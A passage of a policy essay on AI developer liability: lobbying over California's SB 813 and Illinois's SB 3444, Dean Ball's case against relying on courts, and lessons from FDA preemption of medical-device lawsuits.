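The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the first version of SB 813 even though it offered developers near-total protection from injury and property claims. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's standards vague, and both it and TechNet complained that certifiers would exclude industry. These groups may have cared more about who would write the standards than about protection from lawsuits.

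### Lobbying over liability law

Courts in many states are harder to capture than one agency, but a single statute can change the law that all of them apply, for example by capping damages, as Congress did for nuclear power. Ball notes that since the 1980s many states have capped punitive damages, or damages for losses such as pain and suffering.

A high liability cap would mainly protect rich developers. If a legislature capped liability at $5bn in the worked example, the $150m safeguard would save the leader only $75m in expected damages instead of $300m, so the leader would skip it. The follower would still save $30m, because it couldn't pay more than $2bn even without the cap.

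A legislature can also bar certain claims altogether, as SB 3444 would have done. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes OpenAI's support for the bill as a notable shift, because the company had previously focused on opposing restrictive bills.

Federal preemption may be the most powerful method, because one act of Congress can override the law of every state. The RISE Act would have overridden state law for the errors it covered. Congress can also consider widening liability, as with Hawley's AI Agent Accountability Act.

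Developers have so far had little success obtaining liability shields. California's legislature removed the shield from SB 813, and neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act came close to passing. Child and consumer advocacy groups opposed the first version of SB 813, and so did plaintiffs' lawyers, who earn money from liability lawsuits.

Voters may also dislike such bills. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project says, in a WIRED passage quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), that 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he describes it, the question did not mention any conditions, so the result may be weak evidence of how voters would view a safe harbor that developers have to earn.

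### Ball's case against relying on courts

Ball argues that courts are too slow and unpredictable to set the main safety standards for frontier AI. Few tort cases produce a precedent, and judges and jurors without expertise in AI would base the standard on the facts of whichever case reached trial first. Ball fears that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months while they compete with China.

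He also thinks lawsuits are a wasteful way to compensate people, because only about half of the money reaches victims and the rest pays for lawyers and administration. He contrasts this with the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, where about 85% reaches victims.

The vaccine program limits lawsuits against manufacturers but pays injured people from a public fund. Ball's plan would limit lawsuits against AI developers without creating such a fund, so a victim whose attacker had no money would get nothing.

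Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on a model from Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone, Anthropic, as the richer firm, would be the easiest to sue, even if the start-up was more to blame. This may be unfair to Anthropic, but it could reduce risk, because Anthropic can require safeguards from a customer that could not pay for the harm an accident caused.

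Ball also compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which victims generally cannot sue when a customer uses the service to commit a crime. He worries that almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable, so liability could have no natural limit. But unlike an electricity company, which cannot restrict its power to honest customers, a developer can train its model to refuse requests for a computer worm. Telephone and electricity companies are also heavily regulated, as Ball points out, so their protection from lawsuits only weakly supports shielding AI developers unless the certifier sets a demanding standard.

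Certification may not be faster than the courts. Two months after the first version of SB 813 appeared, a judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Her case settled in January 2026, but the state has until 2028 just to decide which auditors qualify.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the first version, pointed out that a court can already consider whether a developer met a certifier's standard. Meeting a good standard will help the developer, and the court can reject a weak one. This leaves developers with some of the uncertainty that Ball wants to remove, but it also keeps a lenient certifier's decision from being final.

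### Lessons from medical devices

American law already makes a similar trade for the riskiest medical devices, such as artificial heart valves. A manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective before selling it. In return, the manufacturer gets substantial protection from lawsuits.

The leading case is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which began when a balloon catheter burst in a patient's coronary artery. The Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the catheter barred the patient's negligence and strict liability claims, because state law could not impose safety requirements different from the federal ones. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules, if state law imposes the same duty.

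In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused this protection for a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared on the grounds that it was similar to devices already on the market. A full approval took the FDA an average of about 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for a clearance. The Court therefore reserved the strongest protection for devices that had passed a thorough government review. SB 3444 would have given developers protection without any outside review.

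The shield has not made the thorough review common. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and approved only 32. Manufacturers seem to prefer the cheaper route when they can use it, even though it leaves them open to lawsuits. (The rules also steer many ordinary devices toward clearance, so this is weak evidence about what AI developers would choose.)

Even a regulator with the power to refuse approval can miss a serious defect. In 2004 the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart, as a change to a device it had already approved. Some of the wires later broke, which could give patients painful shocks or stop the defibrillator from working in an emergency. Medtronic stopped selling them in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed the patients' claims, relying on *Riegel*. Medtronic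 still agreed the next year to pay $268m to settle the litigation, but its legal protection left the patients in a weak bargaining position.

AI developers change their products far more often than device manufacturers do, and a safe harbor could carry over from a tested model to a more dangerous successor. SB 3444 would have allowed this by exempting a developer from writing a new plan or report if it foresaw no material difference in abilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

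It is hard to tell whether the shield led device manufacturers to take less care. Most federal appeals courts that had considered the shield already recognized it before *Riegel* was decided in 2008, so comparing manufacturers' behavior before and after the decision would not clearly show the shield's effect.

The FDA's review is also mandatory. Even a small device company with little to lose in court has to submit to the review before it can legally sell its product. Ball's certification would be voluntary, so a follower that did not want to pay for it could release its model uncertified.
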